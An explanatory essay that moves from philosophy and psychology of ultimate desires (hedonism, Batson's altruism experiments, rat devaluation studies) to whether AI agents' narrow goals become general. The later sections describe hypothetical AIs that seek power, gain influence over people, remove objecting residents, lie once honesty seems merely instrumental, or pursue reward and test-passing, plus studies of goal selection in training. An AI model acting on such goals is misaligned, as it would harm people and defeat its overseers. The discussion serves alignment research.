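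Feinberg's other argument is the "paradox of hedonism", which says that people who aim only at happiness don't find it. Feinberg imagines Jones, who has no interest in science, nature, art, sport, conversation or anyone's suffering, and who wants only to be happy. Feinberg thinks Jones is bound to be miserable. Since some people are happy, Feinberg concludes that they must want other things for their own sake. But Feinberg's Jones also finds novels dull and music just noise, so he may be miserable because he enjoys nothing. A hedonist who enjoys music and football could do much better.

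Another test offers people the pleasure without the thing they desire. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give someone any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, even though the machine promises more pleasure than they would otherwise have. Hedonists can reply that the thought of abandoning one's family for a tank is unpleasant now, and that people refuse in order to escape that thought. This reply is consistent, but it requires a moment's discomfort to outweigh the prospect of a lifetime's enjoyment. It also makes hedonism much harder to test, since hedonists could then attribute any choice to discomfort at the alternative.

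Sober and Wilson argue from evolution instead. A parent who cares for a child only to feel better must first be upset by the child's need and then believe that helping will end the upset. If either step fails, the child goes without care. A parent who wants the child to do well for the child's sake doesn't depend on that belief. Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that this direct desire was less available to natural selection or took more energy, so they expect evolution to have favoured it for being more reliable. They think people have ultimate desires both for pleasure and for the welfare of others. The philosopher Stephen Stich objects that natural selection could have made the hedonistic parent's belief innate and very hard to dislodge, which would make that parent just as reliable. The evolutionary argument gives some reason to doubt hedonism, but how much depends on facts about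 the mind that nobody has established.

### Lists of basic goods

If hedonism is false, people may still ultimately want only a few things. The legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), and pleasure is not among them. The seven are life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. "Practical reasonableness" means using one's intelligence to shape one's own choices and way of life, and "religion" covers any serious concern with the ultimate order of things. Finnis holds that none of the seven reduces to another, and that other worthwhile pursuits are ways of pursuing one or several of them. For example, someone might join a chess club for play, friendship and knowledge of the game.

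The psychologist Steven Reiss proposed sixteen basic desires: acceptance, curiosity, eating, family, honour, idealism, independence, order, physical activity, power, romance, saving, social contact, status, tranquillity and vengeance. Reiss thought that everyone has all sixteen, but in different strengths, and that these strengths explain much of what a person pursues. Like Butler, he regarded pleasure as a by-product of getting what one wants.

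The two lists differ partly because Finnis asks what makes an action worth choosing, which would exclude vengeance, while Reiss asks what people want, and many people want revenge. Butler had noticed that the desire to harm an enemy is not a desire for anyone's welfare and often does the avenger serious harm, so it is a problem for egoists as well.

Finnis's list of basic goods explains actions by making them intelligible. If someone reading about the Hittites says they just want to know, no further explanation seems necessary. But this doesn't show that a general desire for knowledge led them to read. They may be indifferent to every other ancient people, and may not be curious in general. Classing their interest under "knowledge" would then identify what is good about it, but not where it came from or what would end it.

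Reiss's list is a causal claim, so evidence about people's psychology can count for or against it. The main evidence comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of answers that vary together. In a 1998 paper, Reiss and Susan Havercamp reported on questionnaires in which roughly 2,500 people rated many statements about what they wanted and enjoyed. People who agreed strongly with one statement about food tended to agree with the others, but their answers about food were much less useful for predicting their interest in, for example, revenge. The analysis grouped the statements under fifteen factors, and Reiss later added saving as a sixteenth.

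In its simplest form, the method assumes that a person's answer to statement *i* has two parts:

answer<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>F + e<sub>i</sub>

Here *F* is the person's score on a hidden factor, λ<sub>i</sub> (the "loading") measures how closely the statement follows that factor, and e<sub>i</sub> is whatever is specific to the statement. If all the variables are standardized and the specific parts are unrelated to each other, two statements should correlate at λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should give a correlation of 0.56. The analysis uses many such correlations to find the smallest set of factors that would reproduce them well.

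We would expect a correlation of 0.56 between wanting raspberries and wanting chocolate if a general desire for tasty food produced both. We would also expect it if some people grew up in homes with plenty of both and acquired a separate desire for each. The same correlation could arise if eating chocolate-covered raspberries had taught people who liked one to like the other. The equation is the same in every case because *F* stands for whatever the answers have in common, which may be a desire, a shared upbringing or a habit of agreeing with enthusiastic statements.

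Factor analysis also depends on differences between people. If everyone wanted air equally strongly, answers to statements about air would not vary together and no factor for air would appear, although few desires are more basic. Factor analysis can also reveal only desires that the questionnaire covers, as the late addition of saving shows.

The scores do predict some things outside the questionnaire. Reiss found that people who described themselves as very religious tended to score low on the desire for independence. Results like this suggest that the sixteen headings correspond to real and fairly general differences between people, but they don't show that anyone's specific desires depend on the general ones. Classifying the miser's hoarding as "saving" doesn't explain why this person hoards money and not string. If the miser wants money as a form of saving, stamps or gold should do nearly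 as well, and losing the general desire to save should end the hoarding. Questionnaires that people fill in once can't test either prediction.

The list of ultimate desires might also be very long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Chandra Sripada and Stich's proposal that people acquire ultimate desires to comply with norms, the rules their culture teaches about anything from fairness to table manners. There could then be as many ultimate desires as there are norms. Alternatively, people might have one general desire to comply with norms and learn from each rule what complying requires. We could tell these apart by seeing whether people drop a rule when they learn it was never a norm of their group. Someone with only the general desire should drop it.

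### Helping and the wish for relief

Psychologists have tested the question raised by Lincoln's pigs. People who feel for someone in trouble are more likely to help, but they might do so for the other person's sake or to stop feeling bad. Daniel Batson, a social psychologist, spent decades trying to find out which. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, defend the empathy-altruism hypothesis, according to which empathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the person one feels it for. Empathy here means feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. Batson distinguishes it from personal distress, which is feeling upset or alarmed oneself.

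The rival explanation is that watching someone suffer is unpleasant and people help to end the unpleasantness. If so, they could usually end it by leaving instead. Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) used this alternative in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* They had 44 students watch what looked like live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. Elaine was an accomplice and the video was a recording. After two trials, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked whether the observer would take her place.

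The experimenters varied empathy by showing each observer a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very like or very unlike the observer's own. They varied the ease of escape by telling some observers that if they didn't swap places they could leave, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. Each of the four groups had 11 observers. The table gives the number who agreed to take the shocks.

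| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| **Low empathy** (Elaine is unlike the observer) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| **High empathy** (Elaine is like the observer) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

Observers with little empathy mostly left if they could, as expected if they wanted to stop watching. Observers with a lot of empathy helped whether or not they could leave. If they too had only wanted to stop watching, most of those who could easily leave should have done so.

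Similarity could have affected more than empathy, so a second experiment with 48 students manipulated how they interpreted their own feelings. Each student took a placebo. The experimenters told some that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so these students attributed any such feelings to the pill and saw their reaction to Elaine as mostly distress. They told others that it would make them uneasy, so these students saw their reaction to her as mostly empathy. Among those who saw it as distress, 33% helped when escape was easy and 75% when it was difficult. Among those who saw it as empathy, 83% helped when escape was easy and 58% when it was difficult.

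The groups were small, so the exact percentages mean little. In the high-empathy group, 10 of 11 people helped when leaving was easy, so making it harder to leave could hardly raise the number. Some of these observers may have wanted both to spare Elaine and to feel better, and the first motive may have been enough to make them help. The experiment is evidence that relief was not their only reason for helping, but it can't rule out relief as one of their reasons.

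In a later study, Batson and colleagues made helping less attractive by telling observers that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". High-empathy observers then behaved like low-empathy ones and tended to help only when escape was difficult. Batson's explanation is that they wanted to help Elaine for her own sake, but wanted even more to avoid severe pain. This is reasonable, since an ultimate desire needn't be strong. But it means that a failure to help would not have refuted the altruistic hypothesis either, unless helping also required little sacrifice.

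Egoists have a better reply to the main result. Leaving the room may not end one's distress, because one can go on thinking about the person left behind. Someone whose mother was in serious trouble would hardly find peace of mind by walking away. Stich, Doris and Roedder press this objection to Batson's work in *Altruism*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry that Stich co-wrote, calls the assumption that leaving ends distress "out of sight, out of mind". Observers with little empathy may expect to forget Elaine, while those with a lot of empathy expect her to stay on their minds. If so, the "easy escape" condition gave the second group no escape, and those who wanted only relief would still have had to help, so both hypotheses would predict the same figures.

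Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this by varying how easy people thought it would be to stop thinking about the person in need. Empathy was associated with helping even when people believed that forgetting would be relatively easy. These people could expect relief without helping, whereas people who were free to leave in Batson's experiments may not have expected it. The result makes the egoistic explanation considerably less plausible, at least for situations like these.

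Another egoistic explanation is that the basic good people seek by helping may be avoiding disapproval, which they expect more of when the victim is someone they feel for. In a 1986 experiment by Jim Fultz, Batson and others, students read notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet and then could offer to spend time with her. In one condition, the students used anonymous forms and sealed envelopes so that they would believe nobody would know if they declined. In the other, both the experimenter and Janet would know. In both conditions, students whom the experimenters had told to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than the others, so fear of disapproval doesn't seem to explain the effect of empathy.

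However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people believe in a supernatural being that knows what they do, even when sealed envelopes hide it from other people, and may punish them for it. If they also believe that this being particularly wants them to help those they feel for, they would help in secret for selfish reasons. Batson's experiments did not rule this out, and the entry gives that as one reason for regarding the case for altruism as unfinished. But explaining why students with these beliefs abandoned the Elaine who was unlike them would take some work.

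Some alternatives are neither egoistic nor altruistic. A person might help to uphold a principle or comply with a norm. Helping might also be a habit that persists because it was rewarded in the past, with no desire now behind it. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that people help because they feel a sense of oneness with the other person, and that empathy itself has no effect. Batson and others responded with two experiments that corrected methodological problems in Cialdini's studies, and found that empathy did have an effect. A larger preregistered study by McAuliffe and colleagues (2018), with 680 online participants, also found that empathy is associated with helping. This strengthens the evidence for the effect but doesn't explain why people with empathy help.

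Batson concluded that no known egoistic explanation fits all the results. That seems fair, and the results are substantial evidence against the view that people help only for relief or approval. They are weaker evidence against egoism in general because, as with the miser, people may be seeking some good that nobody has tested for.

### Making the food worthless

Batson's easy exit gave people another way to get relief, the supposed general good. Animal researchers have more often used devaluation (the change in the last column of the table of predictions), which makes the outcome itself worthless to the animal.

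Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, wanted to know whether a rat presses a lever because it expects food. The alternative was that reward had simply stamped in the habit of pressing at the sight of the lever. They ran two experiments, each with the following steps:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever to earn one type of food. They also received a second type that didn't depend on pressing. In the first experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the second they alternated within each session.
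2. Away from the lever, the experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned. They did this by making the rats ill after eating it. A control group acquired an aversion to the free food instead.
3. All the rats then had access to the lever, but pressing it produced no food.

In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less than the rats with an aversion to the free food. Pressing had never brought the rats a food they already disliked, so they could not have learned from experience that it now had a bad result. They must have learned separately that pressing brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant, and then combined the two.

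The third step withholds food because even a rat pressing purely out of habit would soon have stopped if the lever had delivered the spoiled food. The rats in the control group had also been ill and come to dislike a food, so if illness made rats sluggish or put them off the whole apparatus, both groups should have slowed down equally. Adams and Dickinson also let the rats earn the foods again afterwards to check that the two aversions were about equally strong.

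The rats with an aversion to the earned food did not stop pressing the lever altogether. Dickinson later suggested that the remaining pressing was habit. Adams (1982) found that with more training, habit could take over, so that pressing no longer depended on the value of the food. Rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing the lever cut back after devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good. It is not clear how general this effect is. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which they failed to produce it in people by training them for longer.

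The experiments concern how pressing depends on one kind of food, which is a rather specific thing to want. The food presumably matters to a rat because it relieves hunger, and testing that link requires changing the hunger. Bernard Balleine (1992) trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then tested them after they had eaten their fill, again with no food coming from the lever. Rats that had previously eaten that food while full pressed less, but rats that had only ever eaten it while hungry pressed about as much as before. It seems that a rat has to eat a food when full to learn that the food is worth little in that state.

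In these rats, pressing depended on the current value of the food, but that value did not automatically depend on current hunger. The desire to press worked like an instrumental desire, while the value of the food worked more like the maze agent's stored value of 9, which stays the same until new experience changes it. Balleine's result also allows another reading of the experiments Allport cited, in which rats that had learned a task while hungry kept doing it when full. Rather than acquiring an independent motive, they may still have been working for food that they had not yet learned to value less when full.

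Both lines of research change the supposed general good, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the specific behaviour stops. This method is easy to get wrong. If the change doesn't take effect for the agent, the behaviour will persist even though it derives from the general good. This happens when an observer leaves the room but expects to keep thinking about Elaine, or when a rat has never eaten the food on a full stomach. If the change affects too much, as when a stomach bug puts someone off both raspberries and chocolate, the behaviour can stop even though it doesn't derive from that good, which is why Adams and Dickinson needed their control group.

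## Whether narrow goals can give rise to general ones

When an agent fetches gems in order to open doors, its narrow goal derives from a wider one. But an agent might also start with narrow goals and develop a general one from them. This matters for safety because a program whose only goal is to win at chess can do little harm outside chess, however well it plays. If getting better at chess could also give it broader goals, its narrow training would be much less reassuring.

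In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020), Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue that a specialised agent can't become a general one by itself. Richard Ngo, lead author on *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, thinks they overlook what training does. He has also described a process by which narrow goals might merge into broader ones.

### Productive desires

Jebari and Lundborg respond to a scenario they find in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a specialised system becomes a general agent as a by-product of improving itself. They set aside another scenario, in which researchers accidentally build a general agent that they believe is specialised. They think this is also unlikely, but don't give an argument for that.

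A general agent, in their sense, can act in a diverse set of situations. The more a typical situation in the set differs from the one most similar to it, the more diverse the set is. A dog counts as general. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, can handle an enormous number of chess positions, but each is very similar to some other, so it counts as specialised even though it plays better than any human.

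The dog's desires make it general. Jebari and Lundborg call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a diverse set of situations, typically by combining with beliefs to produce new desires. A rabbit that wants to satisfy its hunger and comes to believe there is salad nearby will want to eat the salad. In another place, the same hunger would produce a desire for something else.

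AlphaZero's goal is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. This differs from the goal of winning chess matches, since a program with that goal and enough knowledge of the world would try to talk people into playing against it. A thermostat's "goal" is narrower still. It is only to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer sends a certain signal, which will happen even in a cool room if the sun is shining on the thermometer. If the goal were to make the room comfortable, the thermostat would close the blinds on a sunny day.

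The argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent is general only to the extent that its desires are productive.
2. An agent gets new desires only by deriving them from desires it already has, or through an outside influence.
3. A derived desire is never more productive than the desire it came from.
4. So a specialised agent without outside influence stays specialised.

The second step rests on a difference between beliefs and desires. Someone who believes it is raining can look out of the window and correct the belief if it is wrong, but looking can't show them that they ought to want rain. They will want it only if they have some other desire connected with rain, such as a desire for their garden to grow. In the same way, AlphaZero can keep learning facts about chess without gaining a reason to make paper clips.

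Jebari and Lundborg illustrate the third step with a chess move. AlphaZero can use its desire for a winning position to derive a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but it could not derive the desire to win from the desire to move that pawn.

Some derived desires seem to direct far more behaviour than the desires they come from could. Suppose a collector wants one particular painting and therefore wants money. The desire for money can direct behaviour at work, at the bank and on the stock market. But the desire for the painting also directs behaviour in all those places, through the desire for money, so it is at least as productive. The third step is therefore true more or less by definition.

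The drawback of saving the step this way is that a desire's productivity now depends on what the agent knows. If the collector didn't know that people sell paintings, the same desire would produce very little. So we can't tell how productive a desire is just from how narrow it sounds. Jebari and Lundborg accept this for the imaginary machine that wants to make as many paper clips as possible. It would want to beat AlphaZero at chess if it thought that would lead to more paper clips, and it would want to get people out of the way if it thought they would try to stop it.

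Jebari and Lundborg discuss a similar machine, Iron Ore AI, whose only desire is to produce pig iron from iron ore. At first it knows so little that its makers take it for a specialised tool. As it becomes more intelligent, it learns that there is a lot of ore under human settlements, that removing the settlements is the most effective way to reach it, and that the residents will object. Jebari and Lundborg reply that Iron Ore AI was a general agent from the start, limited only by its lack of intelligence, and that nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake.

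The first half of the reply is consistent with their definitions, but it weakens the practical conclusion. While Iron Ore AI was still ignorant, it would have behaved just like a machine whose desire really was limited to the furnace. If we can identify latent general agents only after they have learned enough to act like general agents, then we can't use the fact that specialised agents stay specialised to determine which systems are safe.

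### The wolf and the sheep

Jebari and Lundborg apply their view to an example from Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017). In a simple computer game, a program moves a character around a maze and earns reward when the character saves sheep. A wolf can kill the character. Tegmark says the program learns that it can't save sheep if the wolf kills the character, and so acquires a goal of self-preservation.

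On the rival account, the program has learned that a certain sequence of left, right, up and down moves gives the highest score, and it doesn't want to preserve itself or save sheep. Jebari and Lundborg say that a program that had learned self-preservation would avoid other predators in the maze, and that this one would not.

This is a good test, but the result depends on how the program was trained. If the wolf always took the same route, a memorised sequence of moves would be enough. If the wolf appeared in random places, the program would have to react to the wolf itself. If training also included bears and snakes, the program might well react to an unfamiliar predator. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent learned to reach a line that moved around, and then pursued a gem it had never seen in training. We can't work out from the concept of desire alone how far a learned goal will extend.

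### Ngo's reply

Ngo objects that if every desire had to come from an earlier desire, an AI could never acquire its first one. Jebari and Lundborg do write at one point that a desire can only come from pre-existing desires, but their considered view allows for an outside influence, such as a programmer, which stops the regress. Much then depends on what counts as an outside influence.

According to Ngo, the argument conflates two ways of acquiring a desire. An agent can think about how to get something it already wants and come to want the means, or something can change the agent itself. For example, a network has no desires before engineers train it on the video game StarCraft. After training, it wants to win because the optimiser adjusted its weights until it behaved that way, not because it reasoned its way to that desire.

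The claim that a derived desire is no more productive than its source applies only to desires that an agent reaches by reasoning. Training can produce a new goal without deriving it from the old one. The optimiser strengthens whatever earns reward, and if the training environment is varied enough, that may be something much more general than what the network pursued before.

To be consistent, Jebari and Lundborg have to treat the optimiser as an outside influence, because they treat evolution as one. Animals with productive desires descend from organisms that had none, which looks like a counterexample to their thesis. They answer that natural selection acted as a kind of "programmer", so the animals' ancestors didn't become general by themselves.

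Ngo points out that the agent can be defined as the policy alone or as the policy together with the optimiser. If it is the policy alone, the optimiser is outside the agent, and the thesis is compatible with anything that training might do. If it includes the optimiser, a single system can begin with no general goals and develop them. A defender of the thesis could say the combined system was general from the start, because its optimiser can adapt the policy to almost any task. Ngo thinks it is a stretch to call a blind optimisation process a general agent. Bostrom's example was a powerful search process, so if such processes count as general agents, Bostrom wasn't describing a specialised agent that becomes general.

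If we treat the optimiser as outside the agent, the remaining claim is roughly that an agent with only narrow goals can't get a general intrinsic goal just by working out how to achieve the narrow ones. That seems right, and it implies that more thinking time or better knowledge of openings won't make AlphaZero want paper clips.

Self-improvement, the original topic, is a less reassuring case. Suppose a chess program can train its own successors and finds that practice at fifty other board games makes a successor stronger at chess. The successor might want to win at games in general, even though the first program never wanted that and chose the training only to improve the successor's chess. The first program's narrow goal would explain why the training took place, but not which goal the successor acquired from it.

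### Agents trained on many tasks

In 2020, AlphaZero was the natural example of a trained agent. Jebari and Lundborg note that a chess program would need reprogramming with a new measure of error before it could learn Tetris. Developers now train a single language model to act as an agent in thousands of different settings.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for this kind of training, includes a stage in which the model practises using software tools on about 2,000 tasks, filtered from 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments. After this stage, the model's score rose from 34.95 to 42.75 on one separate test of tool use and from 74.0 to 83.8 on another. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on only synthetic agent tasks produced substantial gains on three other benchmarks for tool use.

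These results concern skills, and an agent that is good with tools in general could have one general goal, many narrow ones, or a different goal for each request. A productive desire in such an agent could be the desire to do what its user asks. If the agent also believes that the user is asking for a refund, it will want to find the order number. This has the same structure as the example of the rabbit and the salad. Jebari and Lundborg follow Dennett in attributing desires wherever this helps to predict behaviour, so by their standard many language-model agents probably count as general.

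Their thesis allows for this, since the developers supplied the outside influence, and they expected general agents to come from people who set out to build them. But they had called their analysis good news because they thought limiting the creation of general agents was realistic. Companies now build such agents on purpose and sell them, so that reassurance has mostly gone.

The boundary between the agent and the outside influence is also becoming less clear. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how a model helps make its own training tasks, each consisting of a problem, an environment and a way to check the answer. The developers reward the model for making tasks that are difficult and free of serious flaws. For coding tasks, one agent chooses a starting point in an existing project and designs the task, another sets up the environment, several others attempt the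 task, and another inspects the result for errors and loopholes.

A model that writes its own training exercises has some influence over what it will later pursue. Most of the influence still comes from outside the model, because engineers choose the criteria and run the optimiser. Whether such a model develops goals "by itself" is therefore a matter of degree, and we can't conclude much about it from an argument that depends on a sharp line between inside and outside influence.

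### Value systematization

In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) proposes one way training might turn narrow goals into general ones. In this proposal, an agent comes to represent its earlier values (roughly, its intrinsic goals) as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones.

Narrow goals might give rise to general ones in the way that narrow scientific beliefs lead to general theories that explain them. Physicists now treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists explain most animal behaviour as the result of traits that increased fitness. Before Darwin, people had noticed many ways in which animals suit their surroundings. Evolutionary theory replaced these observations with one idea that explained them and corrected some of them.

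Ngo's clearest example involving values is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, such as that people should keep promises and not hurt others. They end up caring mainly about maximising welfare, and treat those intuitions as usually good ways to achieve it. Less drastic examples include a person whose separate worries about whales, rivers and forests turn into environmentalism, and a child who loves winning games and grows up to want to achieve something on a large scale.

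People don't systematise all their preferences. Ngo observes that we rarely feel any urge to do so with our taste in food. Someone who likes raspberries and chocolate can go on liking them without looking for a principle that explains both.

The process involves a trade-off between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, an agent's having some tendency to keep the values it has. A simpler set of values is easier to represent and apply to new cases. Utilitarians, for example, accept some conclusions that most people find appalling because they care much more about simplicity than about conserving their intuitions.

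An AI system might start with several values that training had rewarded, and then systematise them. The table gives some of Ngo's examples.

| Earlier values | Broader value that might replace them |
|---|---|
| Obedience and human morality | Doing what the human would have wanted in some idealised setting |
| Human morality and coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
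| Curiosity, access to more tools, or stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |

The last two are the worrying ones. The agent's earlier values would lead to mostly acceptable behaviour, and holding several of them would give it reasons not to do anything extreme. After systematising them, it might keep behaving well only while this served the broader value. Ngo gives the example of a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

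One commenter on the post found it more plausible that an AI would seek power as a means to other ends, as political movements do. Ngo replied that an agent's final goals are probably related to whatever training rewarded, which likely includes things like curiosity and gaining access to tools. Giving the agent those other ends directly, and seeing whether it still seeks power, would help show which view is right.

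Ngo suggests two ways a neural network's narrow goals could give rise to general ones. First, the optimiser could produce the general goals, because training tends to favour simple solutions. The closest known case is grokking, in which a network that already does well on its training examples suddenly gets much better at new ones after a lot of further training. Second, the model could reason about how its values fit together, and later training could build its conclusions into its weights.

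Ngo acknowledges a difficulty with the appeal to simplicity. "Maximise welfare" is a short description of a goal, but working out what maximises welfare is very complicated. A network that replaced ten rules with this one goal might need a more complex model of the world to act on it, so the network as a whole might not be any simpler.

### Do conflicting values need a system?

Another commenter asked why an agent would make the change. If it values three things and discovers a single principle that roughly generates all three, it still values the three things. It might use the principle to make decisions quickly, but it would check now and then that the principle still served what it cared about.

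Ngo answers that the original values are usually not well defined. Someone with rules against lying and against hurting people has no procedure for cases where telling the truth would hurt someone, and may not be sure what counts as a lie. Systematising the rules would provide answers, and Ngo thinks it reasonable to expect highly capable minds to notice and correct parts of their own thinking that don't make sense.

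Critics reply that conflicting values don't create any such pressure, because people who face a conflict between two rules hesitate, go with whichever feels stronger, and move on. One commenter models this by giving each value a score and having the agent choose the option with the highest total.

A small example shows Ngo's objection. Suppose a friend asks about an awful haircut. Telling the truth scores 4 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and a white lie scores 0 for honesty and 3 for kindness. If *h* and *k* are the weights on the two values, the agent tells the truth when 4*h* is greater than 3*k*. But its experience may hardly constrain these weights, because in most situations only one of the values applies, and any positive weights then give the right answer. Adding up scores therefore produces a decision, but the decision depends on weights that nothing in the agent's values has settled.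 Ngo thinks the model only replaces the problem of choosing between the values with the problem of how to weight them.

Cases of this kind, where the answer is "I don't know", are common in deployed systems. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that set principles from model specifications against each other. These specifications are the documents in which developers describe how they want their models to behave. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI prioritized the principles differently, and the researchers found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications. Evidently, models can act on conflicting principles even if no one has worked out how the principles fit together.

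This supports the critics on one point. A trained network gives some output for every input, so an unsettled conflict doesn't stop it from acting. There will be pressure to systematise only if something discourages arbitrary or inconsistent choices, such as further training or the agent's own desire for consistency. Ngo's final position is also conditional: agents will systematise to the extent that they value simplicity, or to the extent that they have an incomplete picture of the world and value having well-defined preferences across many situations.

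Even then, an agent might settle conflicts by adding exceptions. It could learn to put kindness before honesty when asked about a haircut, but not when asked about medical results. A commenter compares this to expertise in chess, where strong players learn more and more exceptions to the maxims they started with. Another replies that chess players do have one overriding goal, to win. The analogy can't settle whether an agent with many exceptions has a general goal behind them, because that is what we want to find out.

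The human evidence is also weaker than it first appears. Commenters cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that educated Westerners are especially inclined to justify their moral judgements by appeal to harm, and working-class people less so. If the habit comes from a particular kind of education, we can't assume that every intelligent agent will have it. Ngo also expects AI systems to systematise less than people, because artificial networks have more capacity and more data than brains, so they have less need for simplicity.

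In a later post, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo treats an agent's goals as parties that bargain with one another, with the wish to systematise as one more party. A goal that gained influence early might keep it after the agent becomes much more intelligent, much as childhood ambitions still affect an adult's choices. A broad goal could then form without taking over completely. Ngo describes the idea as speculative, and it is particularly uncertain whether a network's individual goals could do anything like bargaining.

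The wish to systematise also matters for Jebari and Lundborg's argument. An agent that reflects on its narrow values and adopts a broader one seems to have produced a more productive desire from less productive ones. They could reply that the broader value came from the agent's desire for simple and consistent values, which was already very productive because it applies to everything the agent does. AlphaZero has no such desire, but a language model might, because it has learned from human writing that includes a great deal of moral philosophy.

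There is little direct evidence that current models systematise their values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares successive models and finds that the values they express become more concentrated, for instance from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Training a base model to follow instructions also concentrates its values, as well as shifting them. Systematising could produce this pattern, but so could training that separately encourages each of a small set of approved values.

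In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted and tested new versions, and could stop at any time. Across 54 runs, the prompts repeatedly emphasized honesty, clarity and curiosity. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped after one to three rewrites, while GPT-4o was still adding material after a hundred in one run that the experimenter extended. This looks more like conservatism than a search for one principle behind the rest. But the experiment changed only the models' instructions, not their weights, and Stroganov measured the prompts' content rather than the models' behavior.

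### Which goal came first

A general goal that formed after the narrow ones can still explain why an agent keeps them. A utilitarian may have first valued honesty because of their upbringing, but now keep to it only because it promotes welfare. If lying promoted welfare instead, they would lie, and so would someone who had been a utilitarian from the start and had derived honesty from that. Changing the general good, as in a devaluation test, therefore shows what a narrow goal depends on now, but not which goal came first.

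To find out whether the general goal or the narrow ones came first, we need to test the agent at several points during training. Suppose engineers train a maze agent to fetch red gems, then red keys, then red balls, and after each stage they offer it a red fire extinguisher with no reward for taking it. If the agent already wanted red things in general, it should go for the extinguisher after learning about gems alone. If it had three separate goals that later merged, it should ignore the extinguisher until it has learned about several red objects. Engineers can run these tests on copies of the network saved at different stages, which is a large advantage over studying human adults without records of their childhoods.

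A late change doesn't by itself show that the narrow goals merged, because the third stage of training might have created the general goal from scratch. Engineers could check this by training a second agent on red balls alone for just as long. If it also goes for the extinguisher, the earlier goals were unnecessary. They could also give other copies different sets of narrow goals, such as red gems, blue gems and green gems. If the broader goal forms out of the narrow ones, these copies should end up pursuing gems rather than red things.

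The opposite process, which Ngo calls value concretization, can hide a general goal that did come first. An agent might learn to acquire resources of all kinds, then train further in a setting where money is the only resource. Wanting money would now earn as much reward as wanting resources, and if wanting money is simpler for the network to represent, the broader goal may disappear. Someone who tested only the finished agent would find only the narrow goal. Testing copies saved earlier in training would show that this goal was once a means to, or an instance of, a more general one.

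Language models already contain general ideas before narrow training begins. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them on examples of the desired behaviour. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes two identical models that learned the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese and not Brie de Meaux. Before that, one had been trained on documents that explained these preferences by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. Li and colleagues found that models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents they were trained on first.

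So the cheese preferences alone didn't determine which broader value a model would adopt. But the documents may have given each model only knowledge of a general value, which the fine-tuning then turned into a goal. To tell whether the general goal came first, researchers would have to test the models after training on the documents but before fine-tuning on the cheese preferences, for example by asking the affordability model to choose between a cheap coat and an expensive one.

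## Which goals training selects

The two models that learned the same cheese preferences could end up with different broader values because they had read different things beforehand. Reinforcement learning also leaves an agent's broader goals undetermined. Suppose engineers reward a coding agent when its program passes a set of tests. The agent might come to want to pass tests for its own sake, in which case this narrow goal doesn't derive from another goal. Or it might want to pass them for the reward, or for some later result that it can reach only by scoring well, in which case the narrow goal derives from a more general one. Each of these agents could write the same programs in training, so we need other reasons to expect one rather than another.

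### A causal graph of selection

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, analyze which goals training selects in terms of cause and effect. They call any computation inside an AI that influences its actions a cognitive pattern. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns whose actions earn high reward, so we can ask how much any pattern's actions cause it to gain influence.

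A motivation, in this sense, is a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. The definition is broad enough to include a tendency to close every bracket in a program, which has little of the flexibility that a goal requires. It describes what the AI does and doesn't imply that the network contains a separate part for each motivation.

Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges the work. A simplified version of their causal graph looks like this:

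actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

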